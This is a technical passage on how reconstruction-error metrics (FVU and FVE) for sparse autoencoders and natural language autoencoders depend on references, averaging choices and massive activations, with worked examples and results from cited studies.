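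*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies this theory to SAEs. It describes a sender and a receiver who agree on the SAE in advance. The sender transmits only the latents, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. The number of active latents stands in for the number of bits, and mean squared error is the distortion. For an NLA, the message would be the description and the budget its length. An active latent is only loosely analogous to a bit, because the receiver needs to know which latent is active and how strongly, so the factor $2^{-2R}$ doesn't carry over to SAEs. But if two groups differ only in scale, a well-fitted tool with a fixed budget should still have the same relative error on both.

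### Where the argument fails

A tool with a fixed noise floor adds the same error to every reconstruction, on top of the minimum for its budget. The line relating error to variance then has a positive intercept, and low-variance groups look harder because their FVU is higher. For example, with 2 bits per dimension and a fixed error of 3, FVU is 0.09 at a variance of 100 and 0.21 at a variance of 20.

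SAEs seem to have an error floor. When Gao and colleagues modeled how error falls as SAEs get more latents, the fit was substantially better if it included a constant error term that remains at any size. Their fitted values for GPT-4 put this constant at a normalized MSE of about 0.20 for SAEs with 32 active latents and 0.18 for those with 128. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which is much harder to model. But the fit describes how error changes with SAE size, not how the floor varies between groups of inputs. The floor might be the same absolute size for every group, which would distort relative error, or proportional to each group's variance, which would not.

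**Variance spread over different numbers of directions.** Two groups can have the same total variance, with one varying along a few directions and the other along many. To get the smallest total error, a code should spend each bit where the most error remains. It starts with the direction of largest variance and brings in others as the remaining errors become level. This common level is $\theta$. Directions whose variance is below $\theta$ get no bits, so their error is their whole variance. Engineers call this reverse water-filling, with $\theta$ as the water level. If direction $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, its share of the bits and the total error are

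$$R_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right), \qquad D = \sum_i \min(\sigma_i^2, \theta) .$$

For example, suppose three directions have variances of 64, 16 and 1 and share a total budget of 4 bits. The water level is then 2, so the directions get 2.5, 1.5 and 0 bits, and their errors are 2, 2 and 1. The table compares this group with two others that have the same budget and total variance of 81.

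| Variance in each direction | Least total error | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 81, 0, 0 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| 64, 16, 1 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 27, 27, 27 | 12.8 | 0.16 |

The relative error differs by a factor of 40 even with ideal codes. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) points out that only the direction with the largest variance gets any bits when the budget is small enough.

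A toy model from Mencattini and colleagues shows how this could affect SAEs. In the model, an activation is the sum of perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each concept present in the text. If every latent stands for a single concept, each active latent removes exactly one unit of squared error. An SAE with 5 active latents then leaves half of the squared length unexplained when 10 concepts are present, but three quarters when 20 are. If the squared length doubled because the same 10 concepts were represented more strongly, the unexplained share would stay at half. So when a group's activations vary more, the effect on the unexplained share depends on whether they are larger or contain more concepts.

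**The tool may not have been trained on the group.** The formula gives the error of a code designed for the group, whereas most interpretability tools learn from a general mix of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on medical text explained more variance than broad-domain SAEs. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) kept a general SAE and trained a second one on the first one's errors in a particular domain, which consistently improved reconstruction for Russian text, chemistry and UN debates. A high relative error on chemistry may therefore reflect how little chemistry the SAE saw in training. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the tool on chemistry may not care about the reason, but the score isn't evidence that chemistry is inherently hard to represent.

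Such mismatches are common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model with pretraining documents, then applied it to chats with later versions of the model. Mild mismatches may do little harm. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found no significant change in FVE when they used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on a version lightly finetuned for a more human tone. But the same NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

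### What to hold constant

A difference in scores is evidence about the inputs only if the tool, its budget (active latents or length of text), the preprocessing of the activations, and the selection of samples are all the same. In some comparisons they can't be, and the evaluator then has to match them as closely as possible.

| Comparison | Tool | Budget | Preprocessing and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
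| Token positions | The same | Equal at every position | The same texts and context length |
| Text domains | The same, trained on all the domains or on none | Equal in every domain | Equal text lengths, one rule for excluding tokens |
| Layers | One per layer, trained the same way | Equal total and active latents, or text length | The same tokens, rescaled the same way |
| Models | One per model, trained the same way | Equal, though larger models may need more | The same texts, rescaled the same way |
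| Fine-tuned copies | The original model's | Equal for every copy | The same prompts and positions, the original model's mean and variance |

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors between SAEs with different total numbers of latents is "not a fair comparison", because more latents make a low error easier to achieve. They also found that, with 32 active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed SAEs with more total latents to reach the same error. Giving SAEs the same budget of latents therefore doesn't make them equally adequate for models of different sizes.

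Researchers usually report the number of active latents as an average over tokens, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does, and this can hide large differences between groups. Naihin and Stambler used a common type of SAE that shares one budget of active latents across a batch of tokens. Their standard SAE averaged 80 active latents per token overall but used 328 on one subset of tokens. For NLAs, it also matters which part of the text is missing. The NLA in *some observations about nla explanations* usually wrote three short paragraphs, the last about the current token. Removing the last paragraph raised the error much more than removing the first two, so a length limit could harm inputs with long descriptions the most.

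Sample selection can matter even more. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of every text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Without such a rule, a domain of short documents could look easy because more of its tokens come early. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that fewer than one token in a thousand, with activations ten to a hundred times as long as the others, accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B. The study therefore cut all texts to a common length and, at every layer of every model, excluded tokens whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median. With those tokens included, a comparison between layers would mostly have shown how well the SAEs handled a few extreme activations.

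## Choosing a reference for reconstruction error

A researcher who holds the tool, its budget and the samples constant still has to choose a reference, the quantity to divide the error by. The reference is usually the average squared distance of the activations from a fixed point, which can be zero, the mean of all the data, or the mean of one group of inputs. Some researchers also scale every activation to length 1 first. These choices affect the size of a difficulty gradient and sometimes whether there is one.

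### How the references are related

Take a group of $n$ activations with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $V_g$ around that mean, and let $c$ be any fixed point. Each activation's distance from $c$ splits into two steps, $x_i - c = (x_i - \mu_g) + (\mu_g - c)$. Squaring this and averaging over the group gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - c \rVert^2 = V_g + \lVert \mu_g - c \rVert^2 + 2\,(\mu_g - c)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu_g).$$

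The last term is zero because deviations from a mean average out, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - c \rVert^2 = V_g + \lVert \mu_g - c \rVert^2 .$$

If $c$ is the mean of all the data, a group's spread around $c$ equals the group's own variance plus the squared distance between the two means. If $c$ is zero, the group's average squared length equals its variance plus the squared length of its mean. The extra term disappears only when $c$ is the group's own mean, which makes $V_g$ the smallest possible reference. For the same error, a group therefore never scores higher against its own mean than against the global mean or zero. Switching from the global mean to the group's own mean lowers the score most for a narrow group far from the global mean, because most of its spread around the global mean comes from the distance between the two means.

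In a constructed example, a tool makes a squared error of 10 on each of two equally large groups, web text and templated messages. The variance is 80 for the web text and 20 for the templated messages. Each group's mean has a squared length of 320 and lies at a squared distance of 20 from the global mean.

| Reference | Value for web text | Value for messages | Score on web text | Score on messages |
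|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length from zero | 400 | 340 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Variance of all the data | 70 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Group's spread around the global mean | 100 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Group's own variance | 80 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The tool's errors never change, but the gap between the groups ranges from zero to 0.38.

### Squared length from zero

With this reference, a score of 0 means the tool does no better than returning a vector of zeros. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* uses this reference to check its SAEs. The paper calls the result explained variance, as is customary, but notes that the activations are not centered, so the score is the fraction of their squared length that the SAE recovers.

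A reconstruction can easily score well against a vector of zeros when all activations share a large common component. In the example above, the average squared length is 370, and always returning the global mean leaves an error of 70, which scores 0.81 against zeros. A tool that scores 0.95 against zeros leaves an error of 18.5, which is 26% of the variance, so its FVE is only 0.74.

The reference gives better scores to groups whose activations lie far from zero, whether or not those activations differ much from one another. It can also make a gradient almost disappear, as in the first row of the table, because the common component makes up most of both denominators.

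*SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE for several language models, uses zero as the reference during training and each model's mean activation during evaluation. The training loss divides the squared error at each position by the squared length of that activation. This is the same as dividing both the activation and its reconstruction by the activation's length before comparing them, so long activations don't dominate the loss. The evaluation score is FVE around each model's mean. An SAE that returned the mean for every token might therefore have a fairly low training loss, but its FVE would be 0.

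### The mean of all data

The simplest way to use the global mean is to divide every group's error by the variance of the whole collection. A score of 0 for the whole collection means that the tool does no better than always returning the global mean, but for a single group it means only that the group's error is as large as the collection's variance. Since the denominator is the same for every group, it can't create a gradient across groups. The scores rank groups by absolute error, which favors less varied groups if error rises with variance.

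A researcher can instead divide each group's error by that group's spread around the global mean. For every group, a score of 0 then means that the tool does no better than always returning the global mean. This version favors groups far from the global mean, because a tool can score well on them just by recognizing which group an input belongs to.

Suppose a mostly English collection contains some Japanese texts. Their activations have a variance of 50, and their mean lies at a squared distance of 150 from the global mean. A tool that returned the average Japanese activation for every Japanese text would have an error of 50 against a reference of 200, so it would score 0.75. It would preserve no differences among the Japanese texts, and its score against their own variance would be 0. The 0.75 is fair if the tool is meant to recognize the language, among other things, but it would mislead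 an auditor who already knows that the text is Japanese.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses a slightly different numerator. It defines FVE as one minus the ratio of the variance of the residuals (activation minus reconstruction) to the variance of the activations, both over all scored tokens. By the identity above, the mean squared error equals the variance of the residuals plus the squared length of the average residual. This definition leaves out the average residual, so a constant offset in the reconstructions doesn't lower the score. A score of 0 then means the reconstructions score no better than any constant reconstruction, even one far from the mean.

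Using residual variance instead of squared error probably matters little over a whole dataset, because an SAE's decoder usually adds a learned constant that can absorb an overall offset. It could matter a lot if someone applied the formula to one group at a time. Suppose a tool's reconstructions of templated messages are all off by the same vector, of squared length 8, plus some scatter that adds 2 to the squared error. The group's variance is 20, so the FVE is 0.50 using the squared error of 10 and 0.90 using the residual variance of 2.

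### The group's own mean

A score of 0 against the group's own mean indicates that the tool does no better than a system given only the input's group. This mean is the right reference for measuring whether a tool preserves differences within a group, but it gives widely spread groups higher scores for the same reconstruction error.

Researchers can end up using each domain's own mean as the reference without intending to. Šekrst and Geld describe the baseline for an NLA's FVE as the mean activation over the evaluation set. That is the global mean if someone evaluates the NLA on all the data at once, but the domain's mean if they evaluate one domain at a time, even though the formula and code are the same.

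Variance across prompts can be zero when a researcher groups activations by token position. In a causal language model, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that tokens before the user's prompt, such as those in the system prompt, therefore have the same activations whatever the user writes. Each of these positions has zero variance, so its FVE is undefined. If small differences remained, even a modest error would make the FVE very negative.

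Yet when Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave NLAs the difference between a finetune's activation and the original model's, the descriptions revealed the finetune's secret word most reliably at these positions, before the user's prompt. An auditor who chose positions by their FVE, measured against each position's own variance, would have ruled out the most useful ones.

### Scaling each activation to length 1

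When every activation has length 1, the average squared length is also 1. Setting $c = 0$ in the identity then gives $1 = \text{Var} + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$, so the variance is $1 - \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$.

The squared length of the mean also equals the average of $x_i \cdot x_j$ over all pairs of activations. For activations of length 1, this product is the cosine of the angle between them, so a squared mean length of 0.8 means that two randomly chosen activations have a cosine of 0.8 on average.

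If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error depends only on its cosine with the activation:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(x, \hat{x})), \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{2\,(1 - \overline{\cos})}{1 - \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine between activations and their reconstructions.

In a constructed example, the mean activation has a squared length of 0.5 in one group and 0.8 in another, and the tool makes a squared error of 0.1 on both. The variances are 0.5 and 0.2, so FVE is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, even though the average cosine between activation and reconstruction is 0.95 in both. Merging the groups in equal numbers gives an FVE of 0.72 if their means point in the same direction and 0.85 if the means are perpendicular.

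Scaling removes differences in length. Two activations that point the same way become identical, even if one was a hundred times as long, and neither counts for more in the average. In Gemma-3-27B, a few activations are much longer than the rest and produced a long tail of large errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a logarithm to the training reward to compress this tail. They now scale the activations before computing errors, so the logarithm no longer serves its original purpose.

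The drawback is that the NLA's score contains no information about length. A perfect FVE would mean only that the NLA recovers every direction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing an activation in Claude Opus 4.6 with an edited reconstruction, they had to take the length from the original activation.

Scaling does not remove differences in concentration (how closely a group's activations align), and these differences are likely to matter in practice. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues note in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that a few fixed coordinates account for most of an activation's length at the layers NLAs read. If those coordinates had the same values throughout a group and made up 80% of the squared length, the variance could be at most 0.2.

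The meaning of a zero score also changes slightly if the researcher rescales the reconstructions to length 1, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues do. The tool then cannot return the mean, which is shorter than 1. The best constant answer is a vector of length 1 in the mean's direction. Its average error is $2(1 - \lVert \bar{x} \rVert)$, which is larger than the variance, so its FVE is negative: −0.17 when the squared mean length is 0.5 and −0.06 when it is 0.8. An FVE of 0 is therefore better than any constant answer the tool can return.

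### What NLA scores can be compared

The FVE that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defined for NLAs in May 2026 scales activations to unit length and measures error relative to the variance around the mean activation of a text corpus. A reconstructor can score well above 0 on this scale without any description. Bazzani and Mossing trained one that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, so it removed a little under half of the error left by the tokens-only reconstructor. Some of its score may have come from copying, since its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

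Comparisons within one training run are the most reliable, provided the evaluation data stay the same. The variance is then fixed, so FVE changes only when the error does. During the main training stage, FVE for the Gemma-3-27B NLA rose from 0.38 to 0.71. The unexplained share fell from 0.62 to 0.29, so training cut the squared error by 53%. The same reasoning applies when researchers change only the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly. These drops are real increases in error, but they are small, which suggests that the NLAs don't rely much on hidden codes in the wording.

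**Different models.** The three Claude NLAs had the same training data, and each read a layer about two thirds of the way through its model. The one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot their other tests against FVE, which they call "a model-agnostic measure of training progress". FVE doesn't depend on the units of a model's activations, but it does depend on how concentrated they are. If two NLAs both reach an average cosine of 0.925, but the squared length of the mean activation is 0.5 for one model and 0.6 for the other, their FVEs are 0.70 and 0.63. A modest difference in concentration could therefore produce a noticeable gap in FVE without any difference in error.

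Model size doesn't explain the order either. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that FVE rose with size across four open models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B. They also found that the Llama finetunes with the largest losses still had an FVE comparable to the original Qwen model's. Each model family has its own variance, so the unexplained shares are similar but the errors aren't necessarily. Readers could distinguish the two if researchers published the squared mean length for each model.

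A replication of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, against 0.75 for the original, after training on a fifth as many documents. The smaller training set is the obvious explanation for the lower score, but the two scores may also have been computed against different references. According to its model card, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, the released NLA has an FVE of 0.752 on its training set, which is half chats and half web text. The replication's 0.70 is for web text only.

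If both NLAs made the same squared error, the original's data would need only 21% more variance to produce the whole gap. Mixing chats and web text could supply this. When a share $p$ of the data comes from one source and the rest from another, the distance between the sources' means adds

$$p\,(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

to the average variance within them. For an even mix, this is a quarter of the squared distance. If chats and web text were equally varied, their means would have to lie at a squared distance of 0.84 times that variance. Nobody seems to have published this distance, and chats could also be less varied than web text, which would work in the opposite direction. Scoring both NLAs on the same activations would settle the question.

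The same issue affects comparisons between the open NLAs and the Claude NLAs. About 95% of the Claude NLAs' training text was similar to pretraining data, and in a 95:5 mix the distance between the two means adds less than a fifth as much to the total variance as it does in an even mix.

Finetuning a model can change both an NLA's reconstruction error and the variance of the activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept the original model's variance on neutral prompts as the reference. They also measure how far finetuning moved each activation, as a squared distance divided by the same variance. A shift of 1 means that an activation moved about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically lie from their mean. The table gives their results for the 20 secret-word finetunes of each model.

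| Model | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.309 | 0.720 | −0.075 | 0.177 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.045 | 0.516 | +0.048 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | 0.300 | +0.091 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.019 | 0.263 | +0.045 | 0.097 |

If the reconstructions had stayed where they were while the activations moved in directions unrelated to the existing errors, FVE would have dropped by roughly the size of the shift. It dropped by less than half the shift for Llama on secret-word prompts, and by less than a tenth of it for Gemma-3-27B. The reconstructions therefore seem to have followed much of the movement, even though the NLAs were not trained on these finetunes.

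The variance itself may be less reliable. The neutral set consists of ten short sentences about everyday scenes, such as a bakery's opening hours, with activations taken at four positions in each. If the variance comes from just these 40 activations, it could be well below the variance of activations on ordinary text. That would inflate a model's shifts and its changes in FVE by the same factor, which could differ between models.

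One of the study's results avoids this problem. For individual activations, the researchers fitted a line to the change in FVE against the shift. Both quantities have the same denominator, so it cancels out of the slope. The slope was −0.28 for Llama, −0.10 and −0.08 for the smaller and larger Gemma, and +0.03 for Qwen. Reconstructions that ignored the shift would give a slope of about −1. Llama's NLA therefore handles these shifts worse than the others, regardless of variance.

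Because the denominator is fixed, the rise in FVE for Qwen means that the squared errors got smaller. But finetuning may also have brought the activations closer together, which would leave the NLA with less to reconstruct. In a hypothetical case, the original model has a variance of 0.5 and an error of 0.15, and a finetune has a variance of 0.3 and an error of 0.10. FVE rises from 0.70 to 0.80 if both errors are divided by the original variance, but falls to 0.67 if the finetune's error is divided by its own variance. The NLA's reconstructions would be closer to the activations but would preserve a smaller share of the differences among them. Publishing each finetune's own variance would show whether this happened.

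Torrielli and colleagues instead counted how often an NLA's description of a finetune's activation was relevant to the secret word. They tested twelve finetunes, three for each of the same four models. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Where the text was identical across a model's three finetunes, the descriptions named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and another finetune's word at no more than 2.8%.

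These counts don't depend on the variance of the activations, and they rank the models differently than the changes in FVE do. Descriptions were relevant at 30% of positions for Gemma-3-27B, 28% for Gemma-3-12B, 21% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. Llama ranks last on both measures, but Qwen, the only model whose FVE rose on secret-word prompts, ranks below both Gemmas here. The two studies used different prompts and positions, so the rankings aren't strictly comparable. Still, an auditor choosing an NLA for a finetuned model shouldn't assume that the NLA with the best change in FVE will reveal the most.

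## Averaging over tokens and directions of very different size

After choosing a reference, a researcher still has to combine thousands of tokens into one score. One method, the ratio of totals, divides the sum of the errors by the sum of the references. Another, the mean of ratios, divides each token's error by its reference and then averages the results. People call both results FVU, but they can differ greatly because a few activations lie a hundred times as far from the mean as the rest. Directions also differ in size, and one very large direction can hide most of a tool's error.

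### Weighting tokens by distance or equally

Write $e_i$ for the squared error on token $i$ and $s_i$ for the token's squared distance from the mean. The two scores are

$$\text{ratio of totals} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{s_i}.$$

Multiplying and dividing each error by $s_i$ shows how they are related:

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{e_i}{s_i}.$$

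So the ratio of totals is also an average of the tokens' ratios, but it weights each token by its squared distance from the mean. A token ten times as far from the mean as another counts a hundred times as much.

In a constructed example, 999 tokens each have a squared distance of 100 and an error of 30, and one token has a squared distance of 1,000,000 and an error of 100. The errors add up to 30,070 and the squared distances to 1,099,900, so FVE computed from the totals is 0.97. FVE computed by averaging the per-token ratios is 0.70. The distant token has 91% of the weight in the first score and 0.1% in the second. The tool leaves 30% of the squared distance unexplained on 999 of the 1,000 tokens, but someone told only the 0.97 figure will expect close reconstructions.

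A single token very near the mean activation can distort the mean of ratios. Suppose we add one token with the usual error of 30 at a squared distance of 0.1 from the mean activation. Its ratio is 300, which lowers the averaged FVE from 0.70 to 0.40, while FVE by totals stays at 0.97. If a token lies exactly at the mean activation, the averaged score is undefined. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so few land that close by chance, but it can easily happen when a researcher scores nearly identical inputs against their own mean.

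The gap between the two scores has a simple form. With $r_i = e_i/s_i$ and bars for averages over tokens,

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \bar{r} + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(r, s)}{\bar{s}}.$$

The scores agree when a token's ratio is unrelated to its distance from the mean, which happens when error is proportional to squared distance. If error grows more slowly than that, distant tokens have lower ratios, and the ratio of totals gives the better score.

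This can create a difficulty gradient. If one token in 100 is distant instead of one in 1,000, FVE by totals rises from 0.973 to 0.997, a ninefold drop in the unexplained share. The tool's performance on each kind of token has not changed, and the averaged FVE stays at 0.70.

### What SAEBench and SAELens averaged

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, so SAEBench's definition of explained variance affects many published numbers. SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, both used the mean of ratios.

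This came to light when a researcher compared a clustering method with SAEBench's scores for SAEs. The method replaces each activation with the center of its cluster, much like an SAE with a single active latent. The researcher computed its explained variance by totals, and it seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. The researcher withdrew the result after finding that SAEBench used a different formula. The researcher had also failed to subtract the mean when computing the variance, but this had barely any effect. Clustering may have looked so good partly because giving distant tokens their own cluster removes a lot of variance by totals.

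Other researchers disagreed about what to call the discrepancy. One said they would be very surprised if the mean of ratios were a second definition rather than a bug, because it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. The SAELens code summed errors and references over the coordinates of each activation, divided, and then averaged over tokens. Another researcher read these separate sums as the ratio of totals, which would require summing over tokens before dividing.

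The choice of formula made little difference when ranking SAEs on the same activations, because the two scores were roughly proportional across a set of SAEs. However, the ratio between the scores differed between the two layers tested, so the two formulas could give different results when comparing layers. The same is probably true of text domains, since the covariance term depends on how the activations are spread out.

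The researcher contacted SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both, so anyone comparing explained variances from these programs should check which formula each version used. A small test set with one token very far from the mean would reveal the formula. Scoring a tool that always returns the mean would not, because both formulas then give an FVE of 0.

Averaging by token is still used. Naihin and Stambler write that they follow SAEBench and that their FVE is "computed per token and aggregated". But a plain average over tokens can't give their overall FVE of 0.77, because the FVE of −184 for the quarter of tokens with the longest activations would bring the average down to −45 at best. A median over tokens would be consistent with both numbers.

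Crosscoders are SAEs that reconstruct several sets of activations at once. Concatenating the activations of several layers and computing a single FVU, as total squared error divided by total variance, weights each layer by its variance. The advice in the discussion of SAEBench's formula was to compute a separate score for each layer and average the scores only if they are similar.

### Averaging over coordinates

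A third version of FVU computes the ratio separately for each coordinate of the activation and then averages over coordinates. Each coordinate counts equally, however little it varies, just as each token counts equally in the mean of ratios.

Unlike the others, this version has the drawback of depending on the choice of axes. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, as are their errors, and they have variances of 100 and 1 and errors of 1 and 0.5. Their FVUs are 0.01 and 0.5, which average to 0.255. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change the activations or the reconstructions, but it gives both coordinates a variance of 50.5 and an error of 0.75, so the average falls to 0.015. The ratio of total error to total variance is 1.5/101, or 0.015, with either set of axes.

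### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Massive activations occur on only a few tokens and in only a few coordinates. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how these activations affect explained variance computed from totals.

They trained SAEs on ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, using middle-layer activations on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, with each passage cut off at 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with up to 64 active per token. For most models, they trained three to five SAEs from different random initializations.

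For each model, Delisle and Tan then found the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Massive activations can make this direction account for nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions the content variance.

An error vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The same is true of each activation's distance from the mean. If $w_1$ is the share of the variance along PC1, FVU therefore splits into

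$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there would cost them so much during training. Errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

When PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the usual score understates the content error by a factor of 10, and at 99.9% by a factor of 1,000. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model that Delisle and Tan measured. These are their results on held-out text:

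| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.009 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.020 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
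| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance and leave 33% of the content variance unexplained. By FVU they are the best of the nine, and by content FVU they are the worst. FVU makes Gemma-2-9B look 180 times as hard to reconstruct as Qwen. Content FVU differs by less than a factor of three across all nine models. (Neither score says much about how far the model's loss rises when reconstructions replace the activations. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation with that rise is −0.08 for FVU and 0.15 for content FVU.)

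The same effect can make FVU vary across the layers of one model. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fifth and 45% after the eleventh. If an SAE reconstructed PC1 perfectly and left a fifth of the content variance unexplained at each of these layers, its FVU would be 0.18, 0.013 and 0.11. The middle of the network would look by far the easiest to reconstruct.

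Image models also have massive activations. In DINOv2, a model that processes images in patches, PC1 held 96% of the variance, and the SAEs had an FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.34. Delisle and Tan used a known method to move the massive values into a register, an extra token that does not correspond to any patch. PC1's share fell to 4%, and SAEs trained on the changed activations had an FVU of 0.41, 32 times as high as before, while content FVU rose by only a quarter.

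### Massive activations also move the mean

Massive tokens also pull the mean toward themselves, which raises the reference for all other tokens. Leaving massive tokens out of the score, or giving every token equal weight, doesn't by itself remove this effect.

If a share $p$ of tokens lies at a distance $D$ from the rest, the overall mean is $pD$ from the center of the ordinary tokens. This adds $p^2D^2$ to their average squared distance from that mean. The gap between the two groups adds $p(1-p)D^2$ to the total variance, so the ordinary tokens' references grow by $p/(1-p)$ times that amount.

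In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of tokens were massive by Delisle and Tan's cutoff, and the variance along PC1 was about 890 times the content variance. If all of this PC1 variance comes from the gap between massive and ordinary tokens, it adds about 17 times the content variance to the ordinary tokens' references. Their FVU should then be about 18 times lower than their content FVU, even if the score leaves out every massive token. This is close to the published figures for tokens below a length cutoff, where the Qwen SAEs had an FVU of 0.0135 and a content FVU of 0.278, a factor of 21. For GPT-2, the same calculation predicts a factor of 1.4, which is what Delisle and Tan measured.

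Using the mean of ratios would not fix Qwen's score, because the reference is also too large for ordinary tokens. Anyone who excludes massive tokens should recompute the mean from the remaining tokens.

Qwen's massive tokens have much larger absolute error than ordinary tokens but much smaller relative error. Outside PC1, their squared error was 18 times that of ordinary tokens, so fewer than 2% of the tokens produced about a quarter of the content error. But by the calculation above, this error is only about 0.01% of their squared distance from the mean, compared with 1.4% for ordinary tokens.

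### Token position

In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that the first token positions in a text were the easiest to reconstruct by normalized MSE, and later positions were harder. By downstream loss, however, the first positions did worse. Gemma Scope, which introduced a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models the same year, also plotted error by position.

The first of these gradients reflects absolute error if Gao and colleagues divided by one baseline error for all positions. If they computed a separate baseline for each position, a change in variance could have produced the gradient. The good scores at the first positions suggest a shared baseline. Massive activations often occur at the first position and can be nearly the same regardless of the text, so that position's variance may well be small, and dividing by it would have made the position look hard.

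In GPT-2, the first position probably is easier. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, PC1's share of the variance drops from 97% to 4% without that position, which suggests that nearly all of GPT-2's massive activations occur there. Outside PC1, the unnormalized squared error averaged 247 on GPT-2's massive tokens and 576 on ordinary tokens. This is compatible with the poor result on downstream loss, because later layers attend heavily to tokens with massive activations, and a small error there may do more damage than a larger one elsewhere.

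It is less clear whether later positions are harder in general. An activation late in a text can carry information about everything before it, so the error could well be larger, but the variance might grow for the same reason. Publishing the error and the variance at each position would settle this for Gao and colleagues' SAEs and for Gemma Scope.

The usual score can be misleading here. Delisle and Tan showed this by scoring a released SAE for Pythia-160M on about 100,000 tokens of text, cut into pieces of three different lengths.

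| Context length | Share of variance along PC1 | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

By FVU, the longest contexts look five times as hard as the shortest. By content FVU, they are slightly easier. The likely reason is that longer contexts contain fewer massive activations per token, so the variance shrinks and the same error makes up a larger share of it. If the content variance was the same at all three lengths, the total variance fell by a factor of 5.4 between the first row and the last while the error fell by 8%. This corresponds to an error-variance slope of about 0.05, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the denominator. (The longest contexts also differ in another way, because Delisle and Tan made them by joining separate texts.)

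Leaving out the first position doesn't remove this gradient. FVU still doubles between 128 and 512 tokens, from 0.040 to 0.086, while content FVU falls from 0.203 to 0.191.

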